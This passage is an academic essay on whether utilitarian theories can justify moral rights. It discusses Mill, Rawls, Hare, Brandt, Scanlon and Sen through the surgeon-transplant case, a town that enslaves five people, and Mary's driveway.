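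The American philosopher David Lyons based his interpretation on the fifth chapter. C. L. Ten explains that interpretation in the Victorian Web's *Moral and Non-Moral Appraisals of Conduct*. According to Lyons, Mill uses happiness to evaluate everything people do, including matters of prudence and taste, which lie outside morality. An act that produces less happiness than it could is inexpedient, but it isn't wrong unless utility would justify a coercive social rule against acts of that type. Any harm the rule does counts too. Guilt is the basic sanction, and law and public disapproval need a stronger case because they do further harm. Someone who spends Saturday gardening could perhaps do more good at a homeless shelter. But a rule that made people feel guilty about every free Saturday would probably do more harm than good, so she does nothing wrong.

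Hart also reads Mill's theory of rights as indirect. If people had a right to whatever treatment would produce the most happiness at that moment, their rights would change with circumstances and nobody could rely on them.

The indirect reading gives the healthy person some protection. In the transplant case, the law and public opinion will never punish the surgeon, but her conscience will. It is probably best for surgeons to feel terrible about killing patients for their organs, even when doing so would save more lives. If so, the killing is wrong on this reading.

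Lyons was unsure whether Mill would tell us to do our moral duty when it conflicts with the greatest happiness. Ten thinks Mill must say no, because if happiness is the ultimate end and morality is a means to it, morality has to give way. On this view, the killing would be wrong, but the surgeon should still do it. Lyons argued in the last essay of *Rights, Welfare, and Mill's Moral Theory* that utilitarianism can't support everything Mill claims in his theory of justice.

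Scholars still disagree about whether Mill was an act utilitarian. He told the logician John Venn in a letter that whether a particular act is right or wrong depends on its own consequences, which supports the act-utilitarian reading. But Miller (2017), in *Mill's act-utilitarian interpreters on Utilitarianism chapter V paragraph 14*, criticises three recent attempts to reconcile that reading with what Mill says about punishment.

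The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both views in the book and argues that the one in the fifth chapter contradicts itself. Punishing someone is also an act, so if the test for every act is whether it would be useful to punish people for doing or omitting it, Mill should apply that test to punishment too. Instead, he judges punishment directly by its results. Lyons's reading suggests that when Mill says people "ought" to punish an act, he may mean only that punishing it is expedient, not that they have a moral duty to do so. This removes the contradiction, but then "society ought to protect her" may also mean only that protecting her would be useful.

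### Is a right whatever society ought to protect?

Mill intends his definition of "a right" to match what people already mean by the term, so he does more than stipulate that it means whatever it is useful for society to protect. His example of the two incomes is evidence that the definition does match, but other examples fit less well. Hart recalls that after the war England subsidized certain kinds of farming and let foreign miners work in its coal mines, because the economy needed both. General utility justified giving these farmers and miners legal rights, but nobody argued that the farmers had a moral right to the subsidies or that the miners had a moral right to come.

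Mill could answer that subsidies are a matter of ordinary expediency, while moral rights protect things no human being can do without. Hart agrees that this is the important difference. But it concerns what the protected thing means to the person who has it, and does not depend on general utility.

Under Mill's definition, a moral right also can't be a reason for legal protection, though people often use it as one. They say, for example, that the law should protect freedom of worship because there is a moral right to it. If having the right just means that society should protect this freedom by law or opinion, they have given no reason. To a legislator, then, Mill's rights are summary rights. Bentham had allowed that a person who claims a natural right to a coat may mean that he ought to have a legal right to it, and Hart thinks Mill's definition is close to this. But Bentham added that a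 reason for wanting a right is not yet a right, just as hunger is not bread, and Hart thinks this applies to Mill.

To repair this, he suggests treating the case for enforcement as a measure of how important a right is, not as what it means to have one. Saying that people have a right to worship freely then means that this freedom matters enough to outweigh the costs of protecting it. A freedom that important gives private individuals, as well as governments, a reason to respect it. This helps with another weakness in Mill's wording, which sometimes makes every right sound like a claim on society, even though the healthy person's right not to be killed is primarily a right against the surgeon.

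### Security for everyone, or for enough people?

Everyone needs security, but it doesn't follow that general happiness requires giving it to everyone. Suppose a town has a hundred inhabitants. When the town protects them all, each has 10 units of happiness, for a total of 1,000. If it enslaves five of them, their happiness falls to zero, but their labour raises each of the other ninety-five to 11, so the total rises to 1,045. If no other arrangement does better, then on Mill's definition the five have no right to protection, however badly they need it.

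Mill sets two conditions for a universal right: the thing must be essential to each individual, and general utility must require society to protect it. Hart objects that Mill never shows that the two always go together. A richer idea of happiness, such as the full development of each person's individuality, doesn't help, because one could argue that in some great cultures suppressing a few people allowed everyone else to develop more.

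If the town enslaves only people with some visible trait that the ninety-five lack, the ninety-five may feel safe from being enslaved next. Bentham's objections to slavery have a similar limitation. He thought an owner's gains might outweigh the suffering of a single slave, but he objected that slavery never stops at one and that slaves work less productively than free people. These points may be true, but they make the slaves' claim to freedom depend partly on the productivity of their labour.

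Mill also quotes Bentham's maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The town follows this maxim, because it counts a unit of a slave's happiness as much as a unit of anyone else's. The philosopher Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarians must be assuming an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that they assume only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, whoever has them. This keeps rights out of his premises, but it leaves the five without protection. Mill says that everyone has a right to equal treatment, except when "some recognised social expediency" requires otherwise. The town will say that its prosperity is such an expediency.

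A better defence uses Mill's view that some pleasures are so superior to others that people who know both kinds would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. Riley, in *Mill's Extraordinary Utilitarian Moral Theory*, treats security as a higher kind of utility in this sense. No amount of extra comfort for the ninety-five could then make up for the loss of security to the five. But this doesn't help when the majority's security is also at stake. Another town might make ninety-five people much safer by locking up five who seem dangerous but have done nothing wrong.

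Lyons has a different defence. Because people make mistakes when they calculate case by case, they may promote general welfare best by following principles that protect everyone equally. Hart doubts that this was Mill's reason, at least in *On Liberty*. If the liberty principle were only a safeguard against miscalculation, Mill could have allowed some clearly defined laws that restrict people for their own good. He would also have had to count the pain that religious people feel at other people's unbelief. With few exceptions he refused to do either. He did deny that people may sell themselves into slavery, but his reason was that this would destroy the freedom that the principle protects. Hart concludes that Mill relied on a principle for distributing liberty that doesn't follow from the aim of maximising happiness. In Hart's view, the universal rights are those that protect the essentials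 of each person's life, and general utility plays no part in identifying them.

### To whom does the surgeon owe her duty?

Mill says in one place that injustice involves a person who is "wronged", and in another a "hurt" to some person. If his premise is that the surgeon would wrong the healthy person, it already contains a duty to that person, and so a right. If his premise is only that she would hurt the healthy person, it contains no right, but it is unclear how Mill derives one from it.

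Suppose a king forbids his subjects to injure his soldiers because he needs them for a war. Someone who breaks a soldier's arm hurts an identifiable person, and perhaps the king ought to punish the offender. But so far as the king's needs explain the rule, the offence is against the king. In Mill's argument, the general happiness takes the place of the king's needs. It includes the healthy person's interest in staying alive, but it also includes everyone else's interests, so it isn't obvious why the duty should be to the healthy person in particular. The strength of that person's interest doesn't settle this, because the soldier also has a strong interest in not having his arm broken.

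Mill could point out that the healthy person has a claim on society for protection. But the only reason he gives for why society ought to provide it is, again, general utility. So one can ask whether society owes the healthy person this protection or whether providing it is merely useful.

Mill could give a better answer, although he doesn't spell it out. Useful rules against injury would forbid people to hurt one another and also let the injured person complain, demand compensation, forgive the offender or consent in advance, since she usually knows and cares most about the injury. A patient can agree to an operation, but a soldier can't release anyone from the king's order. If general happiness is a good reason to have rules that give each person this control, then the duties under those rules are owed to her, even though her interests only partly explain why the rules exist. Ben's right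 to have his houseplants watered worked the same way. But the healthy person gets this right only through the rules, so the surgeon needs a reason to follow them even when she could save four more lives by breaking them.

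## Can rules chosen for their good effects amount to rights?

Perhaps the surgeon is not entitled to weigh lives against one another. A utilitarian can choose rules because they do the most good, and those rules may forbid people to decide each case by what would do the most good. Many utilitarians since Mill have tried to derive rights from this idea. They disagree about why the rules should bind someone who can see that breaking them would be better.

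### Rawls on judges and promises

Rawls, later one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, defended it in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). In his example, a boy asks why a man went to jail, and his father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father will say that it protects good people from bad people. A judge looks back at what the robber did, while a legislator designing a penal system looks ahead to its effects. So a utilitarian legislator can set up courts whose judges may punish only the guilty, even when punishing an innocent person would be useful.

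The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that utilitarians would hang an innocent man to stop a wave of cruel crimes if everyone thought him guilty. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do this. He imagines an institution called "telishment", under which senior judges and officials may frame an innocent person during a crime wave whenever they think it would benefit society. A utilitarian legislator would almost certainly reject it. Nobody could check whether the officials were abusing their power. People could not tell whether a convict was a criminal or a victim of telishment, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Telishment would also be a poor deterrent, much as prices would not guide shoppers who learned them only after agreeing to buy.

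This is a good answer to anyone who wants to set up such an institution, but a judge might have a single chance to frame somebody without setting one up. Rawls distinguishes two kinds of rules to explain why she may not reason as a legislator would. Some rules summarise past decisions. A doctor may find in case after case that it is best not to tell dying patients what is wrong with them, and make this her rule. She can drop it whenever a case looks different, because she adopted it only as a guide to what is best in each case. Other rules define a practice, and the actions they govern could not exist without them. Without the rules of baseball, a person could swing a bat but could not strike out. A batter who seriously asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole doesn't understand the game.

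Rawls thinks promising is a practice of this kind. Anna's promise to look after Ben's houseplants is useful because, except in an emergency, she may not weigh the consequences again on Thursday. If she stayed at home and said only that this was slightly better on the whole, people would wonder whether she knew what a promise was. Secret promises bind in the same way. A son who promises his dying father to handle the estate a certain way could break his word without weakening anybody's trust. But if the practice let people break secret promises whenever it seemed best, a dying father could not rely on such a promise.

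So a rule can have a utilitarian justification and still not allow utilitarian excuses for breaking it. It is less clear that this gives anyone a reason to follow the rule. A grandmother who lets a child take back a move at chess knows the rules forbid it, but thinks the child's enjoyment matters more. Similarly, Anna may know that the practice doesn't allow her excuse, and break her promise anyway because she cares more about doing good than about following the practice.

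The right not to be killed fits Rawls's account badly, because the surgeon can kill her patient whether or not any rules exist about killing. Rawls himself suspects that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and thinks his account is more useful for understanding legal arguments.

### Four ways from good effects to rights

The theory of R. M. Hare, the utilitarian with whom Mackie argued, covers killing as well as promising. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, people choose principles by asking which ones would best satisfy everyone's preferences if generally accepted. At the intuitive level, where people do most of their moral thinking, they follow these principles without calculating. Mackie, in his essay for Frey's collection, lists several reasons for not calculating. People usually lack time and information, and tend to favour themselves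 and their friends. Even someone who reaches the right answer may be too weak-willed to act on it, or may set a precedent that others misuse. Hare contrasts such people with an imaginary "archangel", who knows everything, has no human weaknesses and can judge each case directly.

In his reply to Mackie, Hare uses an example to show how rights arise. Tom badly wants to sleep with Ann, who would slightly prefer not to just now. If one counts only the strength of their preferences, Ann ought to give in. But we say that she has a right to refuse and that the law should protect it. Hare thinks that equal concern for everyone leads to this unequal treatment, because it serves everyone's interests best if people generally accept a principle that protects their bodies from unwanted interference. Most people would say that Tom's desire, however strong, should not count against Ann at all. Hare counts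 it, but trusts that the total will favour the principle that protects her.

Brandt, in *Utilitarianism and Moral Rights* (1984), also denies that utilitarians have to give up moral rights. He was a rule utilitarian who thought, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates the moral code that would do the most good if most people in a society accepted it. People have whatever rights this code would give them, even if their actual society accepts a worse code. If the surgeon really could save four more lives by killing the healthy person, Hare must say that killing would be the right act, although a well-brought-up surgeon would not do it. Brandt can say that it would be wrong, because the best code forbids it.

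Gray (1984), in *Indirect Utility and Fundamental Rights*, follows what he takes to be Mill's view and uses the general happiness to judge whole systems of rules and traits of character, not to guide conduct directly. One reason is that people who all pursue the general happiness directly may end up with less of it. D. H. Hodgson, whose work Gray calls pioneering, argued in 1967 that promises would be useless among perfect act utilitarians. Each would keep a promise only if the other person was relying on it, but the other person would rely on it only if she already expected it to be kept, so the expectation could never arise. If Hodgson was right, even perfect act utilitarians would need rules.

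Pettit's *The consequentialist can recognise rights* (1988) appeals to a benefit that people can enjoy only if others stop calculating consequences. If your neighbour has a key to your house and will use it whenever coming in would do more good than harm, she may never come in, but you lack the security you would have if she regarded the decision as yours. You always depend on the result of her calculation. She can give you that security only by committing herself to staying out unless you invite her. Gibbard (1984), in *Utilitarianism and Human Rights*, observes that people look to rights for protection, for example from slavery and arbitrary imprisonment. If such protection requires more than escaping harm, even someone who always calculates correctly has a reason to make this kind of commitment.

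Pettit's argument also helps explain why the surgeon's duty is to the healthy person, since that person gets the security. But security is one benefit among others, and the five patients stand to lose their lives. Pettit can point out that the surgeon's commitment protects every patient she will ever treat, and that this protection may well be worth more than five lives. He then has to explain why she shouldn't break the commitment once, in secret.

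### The transplant case in numbers

How well rules protect the healthy person depends on why case-by-case calculation goes wrong. Suppose that surgeons who believe such transplants will work are correct with probability q. When they are correct, killing the healthy person saves five people, and when they are wrong it saves nobody. Either way the healthy person dies. Each killing also costs d other lives, because some people lose their trust in hospitals and stay away. On average, a killing therefore gains

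5q − 1 − d

lives. The figures are only illustrative, but they separate the effect of bad judgement from the effect of lost trust.

If nobody loses trust, d is 0, and killing saves more lives than it takes as long as surgeons are correct more than 20% of the time. Surgeons who were correct in only a third of cases would save 500 people for every 300 they killed. So human error, which Hare emphasises, does little by itself to protect the healthy person. If each killing leads to three other deaths, surgeons have to be correct more than 80% of the time. If it leads to four or more, even a surgeon who never makes a mistake saves no lives on balance, so most of the protection comes from these wider effects.

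A rule is harder to keep secret than a single act, so secrecy may not prevent these harms. Suppose a country's doctors adopt a rule that they may kill a patient for organs when they are certain that the transplants will work and that nobody will find out. If they do this ten times a year and never make a mistake, they kill ten people and save fifty. But the public may well learn what rule doctors accept, even if it never learns of a particular killing. If forty-one people a year then die because they avoid hospitals, the rule does more harm than good, and telishment fails for the same reason.

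So utilitarians have a strong case for a rule against killing patients for their organs, but a much weaker case against a single surgeon who secretly breaks it. She doesn't change the rule, and if she has judged correctly, she saves four lives.

### Mary's driveway

David Lyons thought that utilitarians could not close this gap. Mintoff, in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*, explains Lyons's argument, which is about an ordinary legal right. Mary rents a house with a garage, and only she is allowed to use the driveway. Late one night a neighbour parks there without asking, to spare himself a long cold walk. He correctly expects to move the car in the morning before she needs to get out.

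Most people would say that the neighbour should have asked, but that an ambulance crew on an urgent call may block the driveway even if Mary objects. Lyons says that a right sets an "argumentative threshold". A slightly better outcome, for example, would be enough to justify parking there if Mary had no right, but it is not enough when she has one. Lyons says that a legal right has moral force when it changes what people morally ought to do in this way.

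As Lyons understands utilitarianism, human welfare is the only fundamental basis for judging both laws and acts. A law that gives Mary exclusive use of her driveway is probably for the best. But good laws sometimes require acts that aren't for the best, partly because lawmakers can't practically consider every case. To deter people, laws must also attach penalties to acts, whether or not imposing the penalty does any good on a particular occasion. So utilitarianism can justify the law that protects Mary's driveway and also justify her neighbour in ignoring it.

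The same problem arises for officials. Mary wakes up, sees the car and demands that an official have it towed. The official can see that towing it would be expensive and would ruin the neighbour's morning, while leaving it would hurt nobody. She should consider whether ignoring the complaint would annoy Mary or weaken respect for the law, but a utilitarian would count these effects on welfare anyway. If leaving the car is still slightly better once she has counted everything, Mary's right gives the official no further reason to tow it. A utilitarian official therefore has a reason to enforce the right only when enforcing it would have the best consequences anyway.

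Brandt replied that the difficulty isn't real, because a rule utilitarian can reject Lyons's assumption that utilitarians must judge each act directly by its effects on welfare. The best moral code would surely tell people to respect the rights that good laws confer, because such rights would be of little use if everyone could ignore them for small gains. The code would also make an exception for ambulances. On this view, the neighbour acts wrongly, and the official has a reason to act on Mary's complaint. Mary's right has a threshold, since small gains don't override it but an emergency can. The healthy person's right not to be killed would have a threshold too.

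Hare can't give this answer, because he thinks the right act is ultimately the one with the best consequences. In *Comments on Professor Card's Critique*, Brandt says that Hare's version of utilitarianism seems open to Lyons's objection. Hare would say that people should be extremely reluctant to override such rights and should feel bad if they do. The official should also distrust her impression that she has found a clear gain. This produces something like Lyons's threshold, because small apparent gains are often mistakes and very large ones less often. But an official who really could see that leaving the car was better would have no reason left to respect Mary's right.

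Mintoff explores a different reply, from the theory of rational choice. Forming an intention can be useful, and some philosophers think the intention then gives a person a reason to carry it out. A surgeon who had resolved never to kill a patient would have a reason to refrain she would otherwise lack. But people sometimes have good reason to abandon a resolution. Someone who has resolved to walk to work every day should take the bus if she sprains her ankle. Similarly, the chance to save four more lives seems to give a utilitarian surgeon good reason to abandon her resolution.

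### Do the best rules collapse into case-by-case judgement?

Brandt's reply works only if the best rules differ from an instruction to do whatever is best. If every doctor followed the rule "never kill a patient for organs", some people would die whom a secret killing could have saved. The results would seem to be better if every doctor followed the rule "never kill a patient for organs unless this saves more lives and nobody finds out". One can keep adding exceptions wherever breaking a rule would do more good, until the rules require exactly what act utilitarianism requires. If rule utilitarians refuse to add the exceptions, they seem to care more about rules than about the good the rules are supposed to do. Frey recalls that objections of this kind helped end rule utilitarianism's brief dominance in the 1960s and 1970s.

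Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, thinks the philosopher Brad Hooker has answered this dilemma decisively. Hooker judges rules by what would happen if people accepted them, not by what would happen if people obeyed them perfectly. Teaching children a rule with a thousand exceptions would take a lot of effort, and many would grow up to misuse the exceptions in their own favour. Patients who knew that their doctors accepted an exception for secret killings would be frightened even if no doctor ever used it. A fairly simple rule against killing patients would therefore have better effects than the refined one.

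Hooker answers the charge of caring too much about rules by saying that a rule consequentialist need not aim to maximise the good. She may accept the theory because it fits people's considered moral convictions and gives them an impartial justification. This saves her from contradicting herself, but it weakens the theory as a derivation of rights. If the theory is supported partly by the conviction that the surgeon must not kill the healthy person, it can't be used to prove that conviction to someone who doubts it. The theory's premises still mention no rights, but people's confidence in those premises comes partly from their confidence in rights, so the derivation would not have persuaded Bentham, who rejected natural rights.

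Woodard asks why the reasons for an act should depend on what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, when not everyone will. If the only answer is that the resulting theory matches our convictions about particular cases, the theory can't also explain those convictions. He thinks rule consequentialists do better to say that people have "pattern-based" reasons, reasons to play a part in a good pattern of action. A surgeon who leaves her patient unharmed plays her part in a pattern in which no doctor kills patients, and this may matter to her even if her own act makes no difference to anyone's trust. But Woodard thinks a plausible theory must also recognise reasons that come from the effects of the act itself, and four lives would be a strong reason of that sort. He objects that rule consequentialism weighs the two sorts of reason against each other implausibly.

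Woodard's objection applies only to theories that judge rules by what would happen if people obeyed them, so it doesn't affect Hooker's theory. Still, any rule consequentialist has to explain to the surgeon why the benefits of a rule's general acceptance should determine what she does tonight.

### Can anyone keep the two levels apart?

Frey sides with Bentham and thinks act utilitarians have no use for moral rights. In his view, a complete theory of right and wrong already settles how people should act, and talk of rights distracts them from their reasons for acting. He regards Hare's two levels as the best attempt to make rights more than an appendage to utilitarianism, but doubts that consequentialists will find it attractive.

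One of his doubts is about the calculations. To choose between "keep promises" and "keep important promises", Hare's critical thinker has to estimate what would happen under each principle in every situation where people make promises. This is much harder than estimating the effects of breaking one promise today. A utilitarian who is fairly sure of the gain from breaking a promise today, but only guessing at the effects of the principle, may prefer today's gain. This is a fair point about principles that differ slightly, but a rough guess seems good enough to rule out letting doctors kill their patients.

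Frey also points out that people don't lose their biases when they sit down to choose principles. Some become more anxious or self-absorbed when they have time to think. If only a few people can do critical thinking well, everyone else will have to follow principles without understanding the reasons for them.

A more serious problem arises if the surgeon does think clearly. She might review the case without pressure and conclude that killing the healthy person would be best. If she may use critical thinking whenever she has time, that person's right is no safer than it would be under ordinary act utilitarianism. If she may not, Hare has to explain why, since he regards critical thinking as moral thinking at its best.

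Hare's best explanation is that a good upbringing would make the killing almost unthinkable to her. But Frey worries that habits this strong can outlast their usefulness. Few doctors today would agree with Rawls's doctor, who made it a rule not to tell dying patients what was wrong with them. If her training had made telling them unthinkable, she could not have changed her mind. Hare needs principles that people can revise when circumstances change but won't revise whenever they see a gain, and Frey sees nothing in the theory that guarantees this balance.

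Institutions can manage this better than one person can. A medical council can review the rules in public every few years, while surgeons follow them in the meantime. This is Rawls's division of labour between legislators and judges. It still depends on the surgeon accepting that the decision isn't hers, and a convinced act utilitarian would accept that only as long as doing so was for the best.

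### Accepting the verdict

Some utilitarians would say that the surgeon should kill the healthy person if the case is exactly as described. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) include this among their replies to the transplant case in *The Rights Objection*, but they first doubt that a real surgeon could ever know she was in such a case. Even a small risk of discovery matters. If there is a 1% chance that the public will find out, and a thousand people would then die because they avoid hospitals, the killing causes ten deaths on average through lost trust alone. The surgeon should also remember that most people who judge that a murder would be for the best are mistaken. For practical purposes, doubting the surgeon's knowledge is the best utilitarian reply, and it applies to single acts as well as to rules.

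It doesn't help when the example rules out discovery and error. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest that people's intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Murder almost always does great harm, and people are bad at spotting exceptions, so it is useful for them to feel strongly that they must never murder. The feeling persists even when a philosopher describes an exception. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken. People would also feel strongly that killing the healthy person was wrong if that person had a right not to be killed.

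They also argue that people who protect the healthy person unfairly favour the way things happen to be. If all six had to decide before they knew which of them was healthy, they would choose the killing, because it would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. But the six never made this choice, and it isn't obvious that the healthy person is bound by an agreement she would have made if she had known less.

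Their last argument is that a benevolent onlooker should hope that the five survive, and that it is hard to see how a moral rule could matter more than what such an onlooker hopes for. But a person can hope for something without thinking that anyone is permitted to bring it about. The onlooker might hope that suitable organs will become available after a road accident, but this would not permit anyone to cause an accident.

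A utilitarian who accepts the verdict has a consistent theory. She can still train surgeons to find such killings unthinkable. But she can't say that the healthy person has a right that holds even when violating it would save a net four lives. That person is safe only because surgeons can hardly ever know that killing a patient would be better. Brandt and Hooker offer a stronger right, but they have more trouble explaining why a surgeon who does know this should respect it.

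### Would the rights be equal?

The best rules might also give some people fewer rights than others. Samuel Freeman, in an essay for Ernst and Heilinger's *The Philosophy of Human Rights* (2012), has the same doubt about equal freedom of thought, association and choice of life that Hart had about equal security. Mill wrote that if all mankind but one agreed, they would have no more right to silence the dissenter than he would have to silence them. Freeman agrees, but he can't see how adding up well-being could support this when everyone else finds the dissenter's opinion obnoxious.

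Rule utilitarians can answer the example of the town with five slaves better than Mill did. If a rule let majorities silence obnoxious opinions, they would silence some true ones too, and nobody could be sure of always belonging to the majority. Equal rights are easy to teach and give officials fewer opportunities for abuse. People may also find it humiliating to have fewer rights than their neighbours.

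These are good reasons for equality, but they are stronger in some cases than in others. Freeman, discussing theories that aim at equal well-being, observes that journalists and academics may need much more protection for their speech than plumbers and electricians do. Such theories might also take the vote away from people with bad judgement and compensate them with money. Both suggestions are just as awkward for a utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total well-being. A society could write such distinctions into simple, public rules, and a utilitarian could object only by showing that the rules would do more harm than good. They probably would, but plumbers' equal right to free speech would then depend on a prediction about the effects of unequal rights.

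Freeman mentions a way to strengthen the link between equality and the general good, using an idea Rawls found in Mill. The idea is that people naturally want to live in unity with others and, when this desire is fully developed, don't want advantages that others cannot share. Among such people, unequal rights would make even the privileged less happy. But Freeman replies that one would still have to show that total well-being is greatest in a society where people have developed these feelings, and that the feelings support the particular equal rights liberals defend. Doubts like these have led some consequentialists, among them T. M. Scanlon and Amartya Sen, to count equality or respect for rights as part of what makes an outcome good.

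## Does it help to count fairness, or rights violations themselves, among the outcomes?

A consequentialist can still hold that good outcomes justify acts and rules, but change her account of what makes an outcome good. She might say that an outcome is worse if some people have far less than others, or if somebody violated a right along the way. She would then have to weigh such inequality or rights violations against the 45 extra units of happiness in the town that enslaves five of its hundred inhabitants.

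### Fairness and control as goals

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon had often appealed to rights when he criticised utilitarianism. In *Rights, Goals, and Fairness*, Scanlon (1978) concedes that rights need a justification too, and that he can see no source for one except the human interests that rights protect. Like Hare and Brandt, he uses good outcomes to justify rights and then lets the rights limit what people may do to produce such outcomes. But he disagrees with them about which outcomes are good.

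Scanlon measures a benefit by how important it is, not by how much people want it. Suppose a religious majority desperately wants to make everyone worship as it does, while the minority cares only mildly about religion. If the strength of preferences settled the matter, the majority's zeal would count in favour of coercion. He thinks that zeal has no bearing on how much religious freedom people should have.

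He also counts people's control over what happens to them as a benefit, and he thinks fair procedures and equal distributions can be good in themselves, even when they make no particular person better off. He admits that people often want equality for other reasons, such as relieving poverty or preventing the rich from controlling everyone else's lives. If those problems disappeared, the case for equality would be less pressing, but he thinks some of it would remain.

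These additions fix some weaknesses in welfare totals. Hart, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), complains that utilitarians value people only as places where happiness is located, so they don't mind who has it. Someone who values equality cares how happiness is distributed, and so has a reason to object to the town even though its total is higher. But Scanlon doesn't treat equality as absolute, so a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

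Appealing to equality also misidentifies what is wrong with slavery. The town could introduce a rota, so that five people are slaves at any time and everyone spends a twentieth of her life as one. This arrangement is perfectly equal, and each person would average 10.45 units of happiness, compared with 10 if nobody were ever a slave. It still seems wrong because people lose all control over their lives while they are slaves, so Scanlon's argument for rights depends at least as much on control as on equality.

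### From control to rights

Scanlon explains the role of control with the example of a drought in which each household may take one bucket of water a day. Dudley discovers that some water will be left over and wants to use it on the flowers in the public garden. If the rule exists only to coordinate people who don't know how much the others will take, Dudley has no reason to obey it, because he does know. But the rule may also exist to divide control over the water fairly. Dudley would then be making a decision alone that the rule was meant to share, and perhaps he should tell the others about the surplus so that they can all decide. The right isn't absolute, since people should take more than one bucket if the pump house is on fire.

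Scanlon thinks the case for a right usually has three parts:

1. Without the right, people or institutions would behave in a certain way.
2. The result would be unacceptable, given the interests at stake and the value of fairness and equality.
3. The right would lead to a different result.

Free speech fits this pattern, because officials who could ban dangerous opinions would probably ban criticism of themselves, and a right to speak takes this power away. The argument also helps answer Pettit's question of why free speech often protects lies in a political campaign but not in a courtroom. The power to punish lying witnesses gives a government little power over its critics. For Scanlon, then, rights are protections against dangerous uses of power, and they may differ between societies that face different dangers.

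Scanlon's premises contain no right. He distinguishes being able to make a choice without interference from having a right to make it, and he counts only the ability among his goods. He also treats fairness as a goal, whereas Mackie counted a fair go as a right from the beginning. But if Scanlon calls it "unacceptable" for others to control a person's body because the body is hers to control, he has assumed the right. To avoid this, he has to mean that such control is bad on balance, but then the strength of the right depends on how far the harms of that control outweigh its benefits.

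He has a partial answer to Lyons, who argued that a utilitarian has no reason to respect Mary's right to her driveway when ignoring it would be slightly better. A neighbour who parks there without asking makes a decision that would otherwise have been Mary's. She loses that bit of control even if she never needs the driveway and never finds out. This loss occurs every time someone ignores her right, so it can outweigh a small gain. It is also Mary's own loss, which helps explain why the neighbour's duty is to her.

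Scanlon goes further and says that the value of having a right differs from the harm done by one violation. A right against police searches may be very valuable to someone who doesn't mind being searched today. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a consequentialist officer should think today's search is wrong if little is lost by it. Only the losses that occur in every violation give the officer a reason to follow a good rule today.

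In the transplant case, the loss of control must be weighed against a net gain of four lives. Scanlon admits that control matters relatively less when the stakes are very high and people agree about which outcome is better. He looks for further support in people's attitudes to risk. Anyone might die of a heart attack or under a falling tree, and people are reluctant to accept the added risk that somebody will kill them to save others, even if accepting it would improve their overall chances of a long life. He worries that this reluctance is close to a bias of the lucky against the unlucky.

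Mistrust is a better reason. A person could sensibly join a voluntary insurance scheme whose members are guaranteed an organ if they need one and agree to die as donors if selected. Before joining, she could find out who makes the selection and what safeguards there are. If the scheme were compulsory, she would have to trust her life to people she had no chance to check. If every surgeon could act alone, she would have to trust all of them. If she refuses, she gives up only a slightly better chance of living somewhat longer.

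This supports a rule against such killings, but mistrust gives a surgeon no reason to follow the rule if she knows that she is correct and that nobody will find out. Scanlon concludes that these considerations do not adequately justify the distinction between killing people and letting them die. He later based his moral theory on what people could not reasonably reject.

### Counting violations

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen stayed closer to consequentialism. In *Sen and Consequentialism*, Scanlon (2001) describes Sen as much more attracted to it than Scanlon himself is. Sen proposed that the violation of a right is a bad outcome in itself. Peterson (2008) explains in *The Asymmetry Argument* that, on this view, a violation makes the world worse even if it makes no one unhappy and frustrates no one's preferences. Sen called rights that enter a theory in this way "goal rights".

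In one of Sen's examples, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into Charles's room to find out where Ali has gone. If Charles's right to privacy is a strict side constraint, Donna may not break in. A utilitarian has to count the gang's enjoyment in favour of the beating, and if the gang is large enough, its pleasure may outweigh Ali's pain. Someone who counts rights violations as bad outcomes can say, as most people would, that the beating is much worse than the break-in and that Donna should prevent it.

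Goal rights also protect the healthy person in the transplant case. Suppose each death counts as a loss of 1, and each violation of the right to life adds a further loss of v. If the surgeon kills the healthy person, the loss is 1 + v. If she doesn't, five people die of disease, nobody violates their rights, and the loss is 5. So killing is worse whenever v is more than 4. This protection doesn't depend on fear, mistakes or the chance of discovery.

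Now suppose that the five are not ill. Five murderers are about to kill them, and the surgeon can prevent this only by killing one innocent person. If she kills, the loss is still 1 + v. If she doesn't, there are five deaths and five violations, and the loss is

5(1 + v).

Killing has the better outcome, however large v is, because it avoids a net loss of 4(1 + v). The worse violations are, the stronger the case for committing this one. A theory that requires people to minimise violations therefore can't contain a side constraint against committing them.

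The fourth test for a derivation requires only that ordinary gains in total good not override a right, and goal rights can pass it if violations count heavily enough. But goal rights fail the test that the premises contain no right, because one has to know which rights people have before one can count violations. Sen's theory explains how to weigh rights against one another and against other goods, but it doesn't explain where the rights come from, as Bentham would have asked.

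One could try to do without the right by saying that a killing is a worse outcome than a death from disease. But the victim is equally dead in both cases, so the difference needs explaining. The natural explanation is that a killer wrongs the victim, but he can wrong her in this way only if others owed it to her not to kill her.

### Outcomes that are worse for the person who acts

So far, everyone has ranked outcomes the same way. Sen considered letting the value of an outcome depend on who is evaluating it, and this change does produce a side constraint. *Against Evaluator Relativity* (Regan 1983) gives the example of a morality on which Jones should give his own child's welfare more weight than Smith's child's, while Smith should do the reverse. This need not be arbitrary, because both fathers follow the same instruction to favour their own children.

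Similarly, each person could count killings that she commits as worse than killings by others. Suppose the surgeon counts the violation in a killing by someone else as v, and in a killing of her own as w. Refusing to kill one person to prevent five murders is then better, from her position, if

1 + w > 5(1 + v).

If v is 5, w has to be more than 29. A larger number of murders would require a larger w, so any fixed w gives a right that a great enough disaster would override. An absolute right would require that no number of murders by other people could add up to one committed by her.

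In Peterson's version of the transplant case, the doctor should not kill a patient to save four others, because from the doctor's position the outcome would include a killing he committed. An outside observer might rank the same outcomes differently.

A theory that requires people to minimise their own killings can still require the surgeon to kill an innocent person. Suppose she poisoned five patients this morning, now regrets it, and can save them only with organs from a sixth. She will have killed five people if she leaves the sixth alone, but only one if she kills the sixth, so the theory requires her to kill. Most people would say that she may not kill an innocent person to make up for her own crime. To forbid this, the theory has to give special weight to killings she commits now.

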